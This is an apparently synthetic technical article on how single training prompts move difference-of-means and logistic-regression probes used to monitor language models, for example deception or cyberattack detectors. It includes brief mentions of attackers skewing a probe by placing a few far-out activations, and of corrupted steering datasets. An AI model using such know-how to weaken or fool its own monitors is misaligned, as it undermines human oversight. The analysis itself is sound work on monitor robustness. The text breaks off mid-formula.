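# How single prompts influence difference-of-means and logistic-regression probes

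## What are the two probes, and what does it mean for a prompt to influence them?

A linear probe is a direction in a language model's activation space along which prompts with some property score high and prompts without it score low. The property might be that a statement is true, that a user's request is dangerous, or that an assistant's reply is deceptive. Researchers compute the direction from labelled prompts, usually hundreds or thousands of them. Two common methods are subtracting one class's average activation from the other's and running logistic regression. With either method, every prompt influences the direction, some more than others. Elementary statistics mostly explains how much influence a single prompt has and whether the methods differ in this.

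### From prompt to vector

A language model splits a prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, it has one vector for every token. The vector starts as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table, and each attention or feed-forward block along the way adds its output to it (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*). This running sum is usually called the residual stream, and *Undercurrent* (2026), a paper on running probes inside live systems, describes it as the standard place to probe.

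A prompt of fifty tokens therefore yields fifty vectors per layer, each with several thousand entries, but a simple probe needs only one. Sadeghi and Becker use the last token's vector from a layer a little under halfway up the model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares that choice with averaging over tokens and with a learned weighting, and finds that no method is best in general. Last-token probes ranked last at recognising high-stakes conversations but near the top at recognising sycophancy, where the word that reveals it comes at the end of the reply. Each method represents a prompt as one vector x, called its activation, with length ‖x‖ (its norm).

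Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each layer of a neural network contributes. Linear probes are attractive for monitoring because they require little extra computation. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe w adds little more than one dot product, the score wᵀx, and a comparison with a threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that now run in public versions of Gemini, though the best of the paper's designs are more elaborate than a single direction.

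### Two ways to fit a direction

Take n training prompts with activations x₁, …, xₙ and labels yᵢ, where yᵢ = 1 if the prompt has the property and 0 if it does not. Write μ₊ for the average activation of the positive class and μ₋ for that of the negative class. The difference-of-means probe is

δ = μ₊ − μ₋.

The difference-of-means probe requires no optimisation or tuning. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls it the mass-mean probe, and others have adopted the name.

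Logistic regression treats the score as evidence. It turns θᵀx into a probability, p = 1/(1 + exp(−θᵀx)), and looks for the θ that makes the observed labels most probable without making the weights too large:

minimise over θ: −Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The sum is the logistic loss. A prompt that the probe classifies correctly and confidently adds almost nothing to it, while a confidently misclassified prompt adds an amount that grows roughly in proportion to its score. The second term is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. (The formula omits a constant term; Marks and Tegmark do the same, after subtracting the overall mean from their data.)

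Language-model activations often have more dimensions than the dataset has prompts, so some direction usually separates the training data without error. Doubling the length of such a direction always lowers the loss, so without a penalty the loss has no minimum. Adding the penalty with any positive λ gives it exactly one. As λ shrinks towards zero on such data, the direction approaches the maximum-margin separator, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. People choose λ by convention or by validation. Bajwa and Poesio, for instance, use λ = 10 after rescaling every coordinate to mean zero and variance one.

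The case for preferring the difference of means in this field goes back largely to Marks and Tegmark, who studied true and false statements in the LLaMA-2 models. They worried about cases where truth runs along a direction θ_t and an unrelated feature runs along a direction θ_f that is not at right angles to θ_t. Logistic regression then tilts away from θ_t to avoid interference from that feature, even if the feature is equally common among true and false statements.

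In a two-dimensional example, θ_t is (1, 0) and θ_f is (0.6, 0.8). True statements have activation θ_t and false ones −θ_t, with θ_f added for half the statements in each class and subtracted for the other half. True statements then sit at (1.6, 0.8) and (0.4, −0.8), and false ones at (−0.4, 0.8) and (−1.6, −0.8). The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so δ points along θ_t. The maximum-margin direction is (0.8, −0.6), about 37 degrees away. It is perpendicular to θ_f, so every true statement scores 0.8 along it and every false one −0.8. Along θ_t, true statements score either 0.4 or 1.6. The tilt makes it easier to sort the statements, but it is an error if the goal is to find the direction along which the model represents truth.

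Marks and Tegmark tested this by shifting activations along each probe's direction. The mass-mean direction changed the model's TRUE-or-FALSE output more than the other directions did in seven of eight conditions. For classifying new data from the same source, they recommend a corrected version that multiplies δ by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix, which amounts to Fisher's linear discriminant.

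In later work, Bajwa and Poesio also find that logistic regression detects better and the difference of means steers better for deception and high-stakes conversations. For sycophancy they find the reverse, which they suspect is due more to their data than to the fitting methods. Sadeghi and Becker tested a range of directions from a covariance-corrected probe to plain δ. In all six of their main combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to δ than the best direction for detection was.

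The two methods give different directions on real data. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) fitted both to activations from two large models, reduced to 64 dimensions. The cosine similarity between the directions was mostly below 0.7 on a Twitter dataset (an angle of more than 45 degrees) and around 0.5 on a Reddit dataset (about 60 degrees). All of these comparisons concern which direction is better for some purpose. They don't measure how steady each direction is when the training set changes by one prompt, and a probe could do well in one respect and badly in the other.

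### Removing a prompt

The plainest way to find out what a prompt contributes is to take it out. Fit the probe on all n prompts and call the result w, which stands for δ or θ as the case may be. Remove prompt j, fit again with the same settings, and call the new result w₋ⱼ. The deletion effect is the change

Δⱼ = w₋ⱼ − w.

Influence estimates that change without a second fit. Instead of removing the prompt, we reduce its weight in the fit by a tiny amount, measure how fast w begins to move, and extrapolate in a straight line to zero weight. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought this calculation into modern machine learning. Both ideas, removing a data point and reducing its weight, come from robust statistics and regression diagnostics. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1974) studied what is essentially the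 first derivative of an estimator, and *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) measured each data point's contribution to a least-squares fit. *Logistic Regression Diagnostics* (Pregibon, 1981) extended such measures to logistic regression.

A straight-line extrapolation can badly misestimate the effect of deleting a point. *Assessment of Local Influence* (Cook, 1986) gives a linear-regression example in which removing either of two data points, A or B, changes the fitted values by the same amount. Yet the fit hardly responds to a small cut in A's weight and responds strongly to a small cut in B's. Working back from Cook's figures, the first-order estimate recovers only about 5 per cent of the deletion effect for A, against 99 per cent for B. The fit stays close to A until almost all its weight has gone, because A dominates its own region of the data. Someone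 looking for over-influential prompts would want to catch points like A, so it seems unwise to treat influence and the deletion effect as interchangeable.

Still, probes suit this kind of analysis well. Influence functions have a mixed reputation for tracing the behaviour of whole language models back to their training data, and *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists the theoretical reasons. The derivation assumes that training has reached a true minimum with positive curvature in every direction, which neural networks rarely satisfy, and the effect of leaving out one example varies with the randomness of retraining. Neither objection applies to the two probes. Penalised logistic regression has a single minimum, the difference of means is a closed formula, and refitting either one on the same data gives the same answer up to numerical error. Koh and Liang removed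 training images one at a time from a logistic regression on handwritten digits and refitted it, and the actual changes in loss on a test image closely matched those predicted by influence functions.

### Three ways to measure the change

Suppose removing a prompt turns w into w + Δ. How large is that?

The length of the change in the weight vector, ‖Δ‖, is a reasonable way to rank prompts within a single probe, but comparing it between the two probes is meaningless because their weights are in different units. The entries of the difference of means, δ, are in units of activation. The entries of θ are in inverse units, since θᵀx has to be a pure number, a log-odds. If every activation is multiplied by 10, δ grows tenfold and θ shrinks to a tenth (if λ rises by a factor of 100 to keep the fit equivalent). The ratio between the two raw deletion effects then changes by a factor of 100, although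 the rescaling changes nothing else about the data or the classifications. Differences in scale this large do occur between models. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the average within-class variance per dimension is about 0.01 for a LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 for a Gemma model.

Dividing ‖Δ‖ by ‖w‖ removes the units, but the ratio still includes any part of Δ that lies along w, which only makes the probe longer or shorter. Length has no effect on how a probe ranks prompts, because multiplying every score by the same positive number preserves their order. In logistic regression, the length also depends heavily on λ. Prendergast and Smith (2019), in *Influence functions for Linear Discriminant Analysis*, similarly note that an outlier may change the estimated vector for Fisher's discriminant without doing harm, if the change is along the discriminant direction.

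The angle between w and w + Δ ignores length and keeps the rest. Split Δ into a part a along w (positive if the probe gets longer) and a part of length b at right angles to it. So long as ‖w‖ + a is positive, the angle φ satisfies

tan φ = b / (‖w‖ + a).

If a probe w has length 5, a change of length 1 along w does not rotate it, while a change of length 1 at right angles to w rotates it by about 11 degrees. Multiplying every activation by ten leaves the angle the same for both probes, so the angle change can be used to compare them, provided both directions are in the same coordinates. If someone fits logistic regression to standardised activations, as Bajwa and Poesio do, they need to convert the weights back to the original coordinates before comparing them with δ.

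The third measure is the change in the score of a new prompt, Δᵀx_new. This is closest to what the user of a monitor cares about, and Koh and Liang go one step further by using the change in the loss on a test example. The score change has the same problem with units as the raw weights. One can fix this by dividing each score by the gap between the two classes' average scores, much as Marks and Tegmark scale their directions before steering with them. But the result still depends on the choice of new prompt. If x_new is at right angles to Δ, its score does not change, however far the probe has turned.

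One weakness of the angle is that it counts a turn towards any dimension equally, even one in which activations barely vary and the turn would hardly affect any prompt's score. Prendergast and Smith therefore prefer to compare the scores themselves, using the squared correlation between scores from the original direction and scores from the disturbed one. For comparing two probes on the same data, the angle is simpler and probably good enough, provided one checks the scores of some new prompts when the angle is large.

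A few prompts may produce activations many times longer than the rest. A single extreme value can shift a mean a lot, so one of these prompts could strongly affect the difference of means. Pregibon calls logistic regression "extremely sensitive to outlying responses and extreme points in the design space", and a very long activation is such an extreme point. Does a high-norm prompt have an outsized effect on a probe's direction, and if so, is the effect larger for the difference of means or for logistic regression?

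## How far does removing one prompt move a difference-of-means probe?

One line of algebra gives the deletion effect for the difference of means. Take a positive class of n₊ prompts. Their activations add up to n₊μ₊, so if we remove a prompt with activation x, the other n₊ − 1 add up to n₊μ₊ − x, and their mean is

(n₊μ₊ − x)/(n₊ − 1) = μ₊ − (x − μ₊)/(n₊ − 1).

The negative mean does not move, so the probe δ = μ₊ − μ₋ changes by

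Δ = −(x − μ₊)/(n₊ − 1).

For a negative prompt the same steps give

Δ = +(x − μ₋)/(n₋ − 1),

with the opposite sign because δ subtracts the negative mean. The vector x − μ, a prompt's activation minus the mean of its own class, is its deviation. A prompt's effect on the probe is its deviation divided by the number of prompts left in its class.

The label determines only which mean to measure from and the sign of the change. Whether the probe classifies the prompt correctly has no effect, though it matters a lot for logistic regression. Class size also has a large effect. With 20 positive prompts and 500 negative ones, removing a positive prompt moves the probe about 26 times as far (499/19) as removing a negative prompt that is equally far from its class mean.

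Both formulas are exact, so the first-order influence estimate is hardly needed, but comparing it with the exact result shows how accurate it is. If we reduce a prompt's weight from 1 to 1 − t, the class mean becomes μ − t(x − μ)/(n − t). Extrapolating from the initial rate of change to t = 1 gives a shift of −(x − μ)/n, while the true shift is −(x − μ)/(n − 1). In a class of 100, the estimate is 1 per cent too small for every prompt, so it ranks them correctly. Prendergast and Smith multiply the deletion effect by −(n − 1) to put it on the same scale as the theoretical influence. For a mean, this gives exactly x − μ.

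Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that, in least-squares regression, the first-order estimate of the effect of removing a data point equals the actual effect multiplied by 1 − h. Here h is the point's leverage, a number between 0 and 1 that is high for points far from the rest. The estimate is therefore least accurate for the most extreme points, and ranking points by it can put the wrong one first. A mean is least squares with a constant as the only predictor, so each of the n prompts in a class has leverage 1/n. This is why the estimate for a class mean is too small by the same proportion for every prompt.

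### Where norm comes in

It is tempting to say that a difference of means is "weighted by norm", as if longer activations got more votes. They don't. Each prompt in a class has the same weight, 1/n. Norm matters only because a long activation usually lies far from the class mean. If x has norm r and makes an angle ψ with its class mean μ, the law of cosines gives

‖x − μ‖² = r² + ‖μ‖² − 2r‖μ‖ cos ψ.

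Suppose that ‖μ‖ = 1 and cos ψ = 0.9, so that the prompt points roughly the same way as its class mean. Changing only its norm gives these deviations:

| Norm r | Deviation ‖x − μ‖ | Compared with r = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 1.3 times |
| 1 | 0.45 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.18 | 2.6 times |
| 5 | 4.12 | 9.2 times |
| 10 | 9.11 | 20.4 times |

An activation with five times the ordinary norm has about nine times the influence. The increase is more than proportional because subtracting the mean cancels most of an ordinary activation but leaves most of the extra length. An unusually short activation also has more influence than an ordinary one, but it cannot get very far from the mean. Once r is large, each extra unit of norm adds about one unit of deviation, without limit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes how an attacker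 can use this property to make the mean arbitrarily bad by moving a tiny share of the data far enough away.

The factor of nine depends on how similar the ordinary prompts' activations are. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, took last-token activations from Mistral-7B for 169 descriptions of demographic groups, such as people of a certain age and political party. The average of these vectors was 0.95 times as long as a typical one. If the activations all have a norm of about 1, a typical one deviates from the average by 0.31 (the square root of 1 − 0.95²). An activation pointing in a typical direction but five times as long would deviate by about 4.1, or 13 times as much. Robbani's prompts resemble one another more than the prompts in most training sets do, so the factor would probably be smaller for a varied dataset.

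### What every prompt shares

If the average activation is 0.95 times as long as the individual activations, then the activations have a large component in common. Each activation can be written as x = s + z, where s is the same vector for every prompt and z is the remainder. Both class means contain s, so it cancels in their difference, δ. It also cancels in every deviation x − μ, since x and μ each contain it once. The shared component therefore has no effect on the probe or on any prompt's influence, however large it is.

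For the same reason, subtracting the overall mean from the data beforehand has no effect. Other measurements do need this step. In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) centre their data before computing any metrics, because a few dimensions and a common direction can otherwise dominate comparisons between activations.

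However, the cancellation requires each prompt to have the same amount of s. Suppose s has length 100 and the remainders have deviations of about 1. A prompt with 5 per cent more of the shared component than the others has an extra 0.05s, which is 5 units long. Its norm is about 105 where the others have about 100, yet it has roughly five times the usual influence. Raw norm can therefore be a poor guide to influence. A dataset of very long activations may contain no influential prompts, and a prompt only slightly longer than the rest may be influential. Adler and colleagues mention earlier findings of "massive activations", a few enormous entries that hardly vary with context. Such an entry cancels if it is present in every activation in the dataset, but if it is present in only one, nearly all of it ends up in that prompt's deviation.

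Many datasets consist of contrastive pairs, in which the same question appears once with an answer that shows the property and once with an answer that doesn't. Let v be the difference between the two activations in a pair. With n pairs, δ is the average of the v's, and removing a whole pair changes it by

Δ = −(v − δ)/(n − 1).

Anything that the activations of the two prompts in a pair share cancels in the difference of means, even if no other prompt in the dataset has it. A strange question that produces two activations with very large norms therefore does little harm if the activations are similar. If someone removes only one prompt of the pair, perhaps because a filter flagged it, nothing offsets the other's deviation.

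Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, plotted the lengths of such pair differences for 36 datasets of 500 pairs each, using layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. The distributions were roughly bell-shaped and slightly skewed towards long differences, and none had an obvious second group of extreme pairs. The plots are smoothed, though, so one or two outliers among 500 pairs could be hard to see.

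### Length and angle

A long deviation does not always turn the probe. Let d∥ be the part of the deviation that lies along δ, counted as positive if it points the same way, and let d⊥ be the length of the part at right angles to δ. Removing a positive prompt shortens the probe by d∥/(n₊ − 1) and pushes it sideways by d⊥/(n₊ − 1). Putting these into the earlier formula for the angle change φ gives

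tan φ = d⊥ / ((n₊ − 1)‖δ‖ − d∥),

as long as the denominator is positive. For a negative prompt, n₋ replaces n₊ and the minus sign before d∥ becomes a plus. When the change is small, both versions come to about d⊥/((n − 1)‖δ‖) radians, where n is the size of the prompt's own class.

The table's prompt with norm 5 has a deviation of 4.12. In a class of 101 prompts, with class means half a unit apart, removing this prompt turns the probe by 4.7 degrees if its deviation is entirely at right angles to δ. Under the same assumption, removing the prompt with norm 1 turns the probe by about 0.5 degrees. If the deviation of 4.12 instead lies along δ, removing the norm-5 prompt shortens the probe from 0.50 to 0.46 without turning it.

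In high dimensions the sideways case is much more common. Mistral-7B's activations have 4,096 entries, and a random vector of that size has only about 1/64 of its length along any given line. Real deviations are not random. A prompt with too much of the shared component deviates along s, so its effect depends on the angle between s and δ. But unless something aligns a deviation with the property the probe is meant to detect, nearly all of the deviation turns the probe.

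The angle also depends on ‖δ‖, the distance between the class means. If that distance halves and everything else stays the same, removing a prompt turns the probe about twice as far. A probe for a subtle property, which shifts the average activation only slightly, is therefore easier to disturb than a probe for an obvious one.

Braun's thesis gives some idea of the usual size of these effects. He compared δ computed from random subsets of the pairs with δ computed from all 500. For most of the 36 datasets, the average cosine similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26 degrees. Allowing for the overlap between the subset and the full set, this implies that the part of a typical pair difference perpendicular to δ is about five times as long as δ. Removing one typical pair would then turn the probe by about 3 degrees in a set of 100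 and by about 0.6 degrees in the full set of 500. Most datasets had cosines above 0.9 with 100 pairs, so their typical pairs have smaller effects, though an unusual pair could have a larger one.

Changing the length of a difference-of-means vector doesn't change how a detector ranks prompts, but it can matter when someone uses the vector to intervene on a model. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) compares several ways of doing this. Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along the vector's direction, so the vector's length has no effect. Activation Addition adds a difference of activations to the model's own activations without rescaling it. With this method, one high-norm prompt could change the strength of the intervention, even if the prompt's deviation lies exactly along δ.

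### Scores and thresholds

Removing a positive prompt x changes the score of a new prompt x_new by

Δᵀx_new = −(x − μ₊)ᵀx_new/(n₊ − 1).

This number can be misleadingly large because the new prompt also contains the shared component s. If the deviation of x has any part along s, every new prompt's score moves by roughly the same amount. This common shift doesn't change the ranking of new prompts, but it could make a detector with a fixed threshold flag everything or nothing.

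The natural threshold for a difference-of-means probe moves too, and mostly makes up for this. It sits halfway between the scores of the two class means, at

τ = ½(‖μ₊‖² − ‖μ₋‖²).

Stanford NLP's textbook page *Linear versus nonlinear classifiers* derives this midpoint threshold from Rocchio classification, which assigns each new item to the class whose mean is nearer. When the classes are the same size, subtracting the overall mean from the data and putting the cut-off at zero gives the same threshold. Marks and Tegmark's simplest mass-mean probe uses this convention and turns the score of a centred activation into a probability with the logistic function.

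Write u for the shift in the positive mean, so u = −(x − μ₊)/(n₊ − 1). The new threshold is ½(‖μ₊ + u‖² − ‖μ₋‖²), and multiplying out gives a change of

μ₊ᵀu + ½‖u‖².

The second term is quadratic in the shift. Subtracting the change in the threshold from the change in the score, uᵀx_new, shows how far the new prompt moves relative to the threshold:

uᵀ(x_new − μ₊) − ½‖u‖².

The shared component cancels again, leaving only the new prompt's deviation from the positive mean. (For a negative prompt, μ₋ and n₋ replace μ₊ and n₊, and both signs reverse.) The first term can raise some prompts' scores and lower others. The quadratic term lowers all scores equally, so it changes which prompts the detector flags but not their order.

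In the example with 101 positive prompts, removing the one with norm 5 shifts the mean by 0.041. A prompt at the positive mean clears the threshold by ½‖δ‖² = 0.125. For a new prompt with a deviation of 0.45, the first term is at most 0.018, about 15 per cent of that margin, and the quadratic term is less than 0.001. With only 11 positive prompts, removing one as far from the mean as the one removed above shifts the mean by 0.41. The quadratic term alone is then 0.085, about two-thirds of the margin, and a linear estimate would omit it. Someone using the midpoint threshold with a very small class should therefore recompute the threshold rather than extrapolate it, even though the change in the probe's direction is known exactly.

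### Removing several prompts

Suppose we remove k of the n prompts in one class, and let m be the mean activation of those k. The remaining activations add up to nμ − km, so the class mean moves by

−k(m − μ)/(n − k).

The k separate deletion effects sum to −k(m − μ)/(n − 1), where μ is the mean of all n prompts and m is the mean of the k removed. Removing the k prompts together has an effect (n − 1)/(n − k) times as large, because each removal leaves fewer prompts to average over. For 20 prompts out of 100, the factor is 99/80, or about 1.24. It is the same for every group of 20, whatever the prompts have in common.

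*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) stresses that a group's estimated influence is the sum of its members' influences only because the method uses a first-order approximation, and that the actual effect of retraining without the group need not equal that sum. In logistic regression, *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) found that the summed estimate tends to fall short of the real effect, by amounts that differ between groups. The summed estimate also falls short for a class mean, but when k of the n prompts in a class are removed, it is always (n − k)/n times the real effect, so dividing by that fraction gives the exact value.

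The constant factor makes it easy to find the most influential set. Choose a vector t in advance, such as the activation of a new prompt whose score we care about, and ask which k positive prompts lower tᵀδ the most when removed. The change is

−(1/(n₊ − k)) Σ tᵀ(x − μ₊),

summed over the removed prompts. Each prompt contributes its own term and no term depends on the others, so the best set is the k prompts with the largest values of tᵀ(x − μ₊). If the k prompts may come from both classes, the factors differ between them. It is then enough to try each split, taking the top j positive prompts and the top k − j negative ones (for negatives, those with the lowest values of tᵀ(x − μ₋)), and keep the best of the k + 1 results.

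Hu and colleagues prove that the same approach can fail in linear regression even when every individual effect is known exactly. Removing one of two similar high-leverage points can have little effect because the other keeps the fit nearly unchanged, but removing both can have a large effect. By their formula, removing c identical copies of a point, each with leverage h, has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one. This ratio grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. When h = 1/n, it equals c(n − 1)/(n − c), the same as for a mean.

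m − μ is longer when a group's members deviate from the mean in similar directions. If 20 prompts all deviate by the same vector, m − μ is as long as each deviation. If their deviations are about equally long but point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and m − μ is about √20 ≈ 4.5 times shorter.

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) took 800 contrastive pairs for each of six behaviours, such as power-seeking, replaced or altered a share of them, and measured the change in δ. Replacement follows the same arithmetic as removal. If random text replaces 30 per cent of both classes, the random activations have about the same mean in each and cancel, leaving 0.7δ. If 30 per cent of the pairs have their labels swapped, the result is about 0.7δ − 0.3δ = 0.4δ. Both changes should shorten the probe without turning it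 much. They did so in the Llama model whose geometry Anderson and colleagues report, and swapping labels shortened the probe more than adding random text.

Pairs from a different behaviour all shift the probe in the same direction, and these did turn it. For two behaviours whose directions have a cosine similarity of −0.67, as in one of the study's combinations, replacing 30 per cent of the pairs should turn δ by about 24 degrees if the two directions are equally long. The changes in length harmed steering less than the changes in angle, and Anderson and colleagues note that retuning the steering strength could remove most of the harm from length.

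Because of this cancellation, the effects of single prompts on the probe's angle do not simply add up, so ranking prompts one by one does not work for finding the set that turns the probe furthest. Suppose three prompts in a class have sideways deviations of +4, −4 and +3 along the same line. Removing either of the first two alone turns the probe more than removing the third, but removing both leaves its direction unchanged. The pair that turns it furthest is the first and the third.

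## How far does removing one prompt move a logistic-regression probe?

Logistic regression has no closed formula for θ, so its deletion effect has none either, and the only way to know it exactly is to refit. There is a good approximation that uses nothing but the original fit. Pregibon worked it out in 1981 and remarked that well-designed software could supply such diagnostics essentially "free for the asking". Removing a prompt with activation x and label y changes the probe by about

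Δθ ≈ −S⁻¹(y − p)(x − x̄_w)/(1 − h).

p is the fitted probability that the prompt is positive, x̄_w is a weighted mean of all the activations, S is a matrix that measures the spread of the data, and h is the prompt's leverage. The formulas for both probes contain a deviation from a mean, but only the logistic-regression formula contains the residual, y − p, which causes most of the difference between the two probes.

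### Deriving the one-step estimate

Add a constant term b to the model, so that p = σ(θᵀx + b) with σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and leave b out of the penalty, as is usual. At the minimum of the objective two equations hold:

Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ)xᵢ = λθ and Σᵢ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0.

The first one describes a balance of forces. Each prompt pushes θ along its activation (or against it, for a negative prompt) with a strength equal to the size of its residual, and the penalty pulls θ back towards zero. Taking out prompt j removes the push (yⱼ − pⱼ)xⱼ, so θ moves until the remaining forces balance.

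How far it moves depends on how quickly those forces change as θ changes, which is what the curvature matrix measures. Each prompt adds cxxᵀ to the curvature, where c = p(1 − p). This weight is largest, at 1/4, when the probe is undecided about the prompt, and it is close to zero when the probe is confident, whether rightly or wrongly. Leaving the constant term aside for a moment, the whole curvature matrix is

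H = Σᵢ cᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ + λI,

and without prompt j it is H − cⱼxⱼxⱼᵀ. Newton's method treats the curvature as constant and jumps straight to the point where the forces would then balance. From the old θ, one such jump is

Δθ ≈ −(H − cxxᵀ)⁻¹(y − p)x,

with the subscript j dropped. A standard identity for matrix inverses, the Sherman–Morrison formula, turns (H − cxxᵀ)⁻¹x into H⁻¹x/(1 − h), where h = cxᵀH⁻¹x. One inverse therefore serves for every prompt in the dataset.

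Restoring the constant term means that b readjusts along with θ. The algebra then replaces x by its deviation from the weighted mean x̄_w = Σᵢcᵢxᵢ/Σᵢcᵢ, and H by

S = Σᵢ cᵢ(xᵢ − x̄_w)(xᵢ − x̄_w)ᵀ + λI.

The leverage becomes

h = c[1/Σᵢcᵢ + (x − x̄_w)ᵀS⁻¹(x − x̄_w)],

and the result is the formula at the start of the section. Rodríguez, in *Regression Diagnostics for Binary Data*, describes the same step in another way. The usual algorithm for logistic regression solves a series of weighted linear regressions. If it starts from the old fit and stops after one round, the deletion formulas of ordinary linear regression apply.

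The Newton step holds only the curvature of the remaining prompts' loss fixed. The curvature of the removed prompt's loss doesn't matter, because that loss plays no part in the new fit. The estimate becomes inaccurate when the removal changes the other prompts' scores enough to change their weights p(1 − p). In the lecture slides *Logistic regression*, Breheny calls such approximations usually pretty good but warns that they can be quite far off for a point with very large influence.

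### Reading the formula

A prompt's label can greatly change how far removing it moves a logistic-regression probe. Suppose two prompts in the dataset have the same activation but opposite labels, and the probe gives both a 0.9 probability of being positive. The residual is 0.1 for the positive prompt and −0.9 for the negative one. The rest of the formula is the same for both, so removing the negative prompt moves θ nine times as far.

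For example, suppose θ has length 1, the shared activation lies 5 units from x̄_w, and S equals 50 in every direction. If the decision boundary passes through x̄_w and the activation's probability is 0.9, the activation lies about 2.2 units from x̄_w along θ and 4.5 units perpendicular to it. Its leverage is about 0.045. Removing the positive prompt turns the probe by 0.5 degrees, and removing the negative one turns it by 4.6 degrees.

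The deviation x − x̄_w is now measured from a weighted mean over both classes, which prompts near the decision boundary dominate. A component that all activations share still cancels, as it does for the difference of means, but only if the regression includes a constant term or the data are centred first. Otherwise, the shared component stays in every prompt's push and in the curvature.

Multiplying by S⁻¹ makes the change larger in directions where the data vary little. If the uncertain prompts already spread widely along some direction, they hold θ firmly there and one prompt less makes little difference. Along a direction in which no other prompt varies, only the penalty resists, and the push gets divided by λ alone. Δθ therefore needn't point the same way as the deviation. (When λ is very large S is close to λI, which brings the two probes together.)

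A prompt's leverage, h, is its own share of the curvature in the direction of its activation. Removing the prompt removes that share, so less curvature remains in that direction than S suggests, and dividing the estimated change by 1 − h corrects for this. The correction adds 11 per cent to the change when the leverage is 0.1 and multiplies it by ten when the leverage is 0.9. The leverages sum to at most the number of fitted coefficients, which is d + 1 for activations with d entries. Their average is therefore at most (d + 1)/n, so they can't all be high unless the data are high-dimensional.

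High leverage on its own doesn't make a prompt influential. statsmodels' *Influence Measures for GLM Logit*, a worked example from a Python statistics library, reruns a small dataset that Pregibon used, with 39 cases and two predictors. The outcome is whether blood vessels constricted after a breath. The overall effect of a deletion is summarised there by Cook's distance, which combines residual and leverage:

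| Case | Leverage | Standardised residual | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.09 | 3.7 | 0.43 |
| 18 | 0.10 | 3.1 | 0.33 |
| 31 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.06 |

The average leverage in this dataset is 3/39, or about 0.08, and cases 4 and 18 are close to it. They are influential because the model predicted them badly. Calculating from the residual, the model gave constriction in case 4 a probability of only about 7 per cent, but constriction occurred. Case 31 has nearly three times the leverage of case 4 but about an eighth of its Cook's distance. According to statsmodels, one-step figures tend to understate large changes, though the influential cases still stand out.

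### The effect of norm

A long activation usually lies far from the centre of the data, which increases its push. It also tends to have an extreme score, which changes its residual. Suppose the data are centred so that the decision boundary passes through the origin, and we stretch one prompt's activation without changing its direction. The prompt's score scales in proportion to the activation's norm. Let z be the score in favour of the prompt's own label, so that z is positive when the probe classifies the prompt correctly. The size of the residual is σ(−z), so norm times residual is proportional to |z|σ(−z).

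| Size of score | Residual, correct | Score × residual, correct | Residual, misclassified | Score × residual, misclassified | Curvature, z²p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| 1.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| 2.4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 2.20 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.03 | 0.993 | 4.97 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 0.005 |

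For a correctly classified prompt, the product zσ(−z) peaks at z ≈ 1.28, where the probe gives the right label a probability of 78 per cent. Beyond that point the residual shrinks exponentially while the norm grows only linearly, so the push falls towards zero. The push from a correctly classified prompt with a score of 2 is about 500 times that from a prompt in the same direction with five times the norm. For a misclassified prompt, the residual can't exceed 1 but doesn't shrink as the norm grows, so the push keeps growing in proportion to the norm.

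The last column is the prompt's own contribution to the curvature, which is the same whether the prompt is correct or not. If the rest of the data stay fixed, leverage rises and falls with this contribution. The contribution peaks at a score of about 2.4, or a probability of 0.92, and beyond that point longer activations have less leverage. SAS's statistics manual, *The LOGISTIC Procedure*, similarly warns that when the fitted probability is below about 0.1 or above about 0.9, leverage may be greatly reduced and is no longer a good sign of how far out a point lies. Sorting by logistic leverage to find extreme activations could therefore miss the longest ones.

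All this assumes that the extra length changes the score. If it is perpendicular to θ, the score and the weight p(1 − p) don't change, but the curvature grows with the square of the norm, so leverage rises towards 1.

In logistic regression, shifting the fit towards a confidently misclassified prompt barely reduces that prompt's residual. In least squares, a point that pulls the fit towards itself reduces its own residual, and the reduction grows with its leverage. In logistic regression, a prompt with z = −5 has a residual of 0.993, and if the fit shifts towards it until z = −4, the residual is still 0.982, only about 1 per cent smaller. The sigmoid is nearly flat in this range, so the prompt's weight p(1 − p) is also tiny, and the factor 1/(1 − h) stays close to 1 unless the activation's norm is large enough to compensate.

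The growth does stop eventually. The score in the table comes from a fit that includes the prompt, and a long prompt affects that fit. Write z₋ for the score it would get from a probe fitted without it. If the curvature of the other prompts stays fixed, the two scores satisfy

z = z₋ + gσ(−z),

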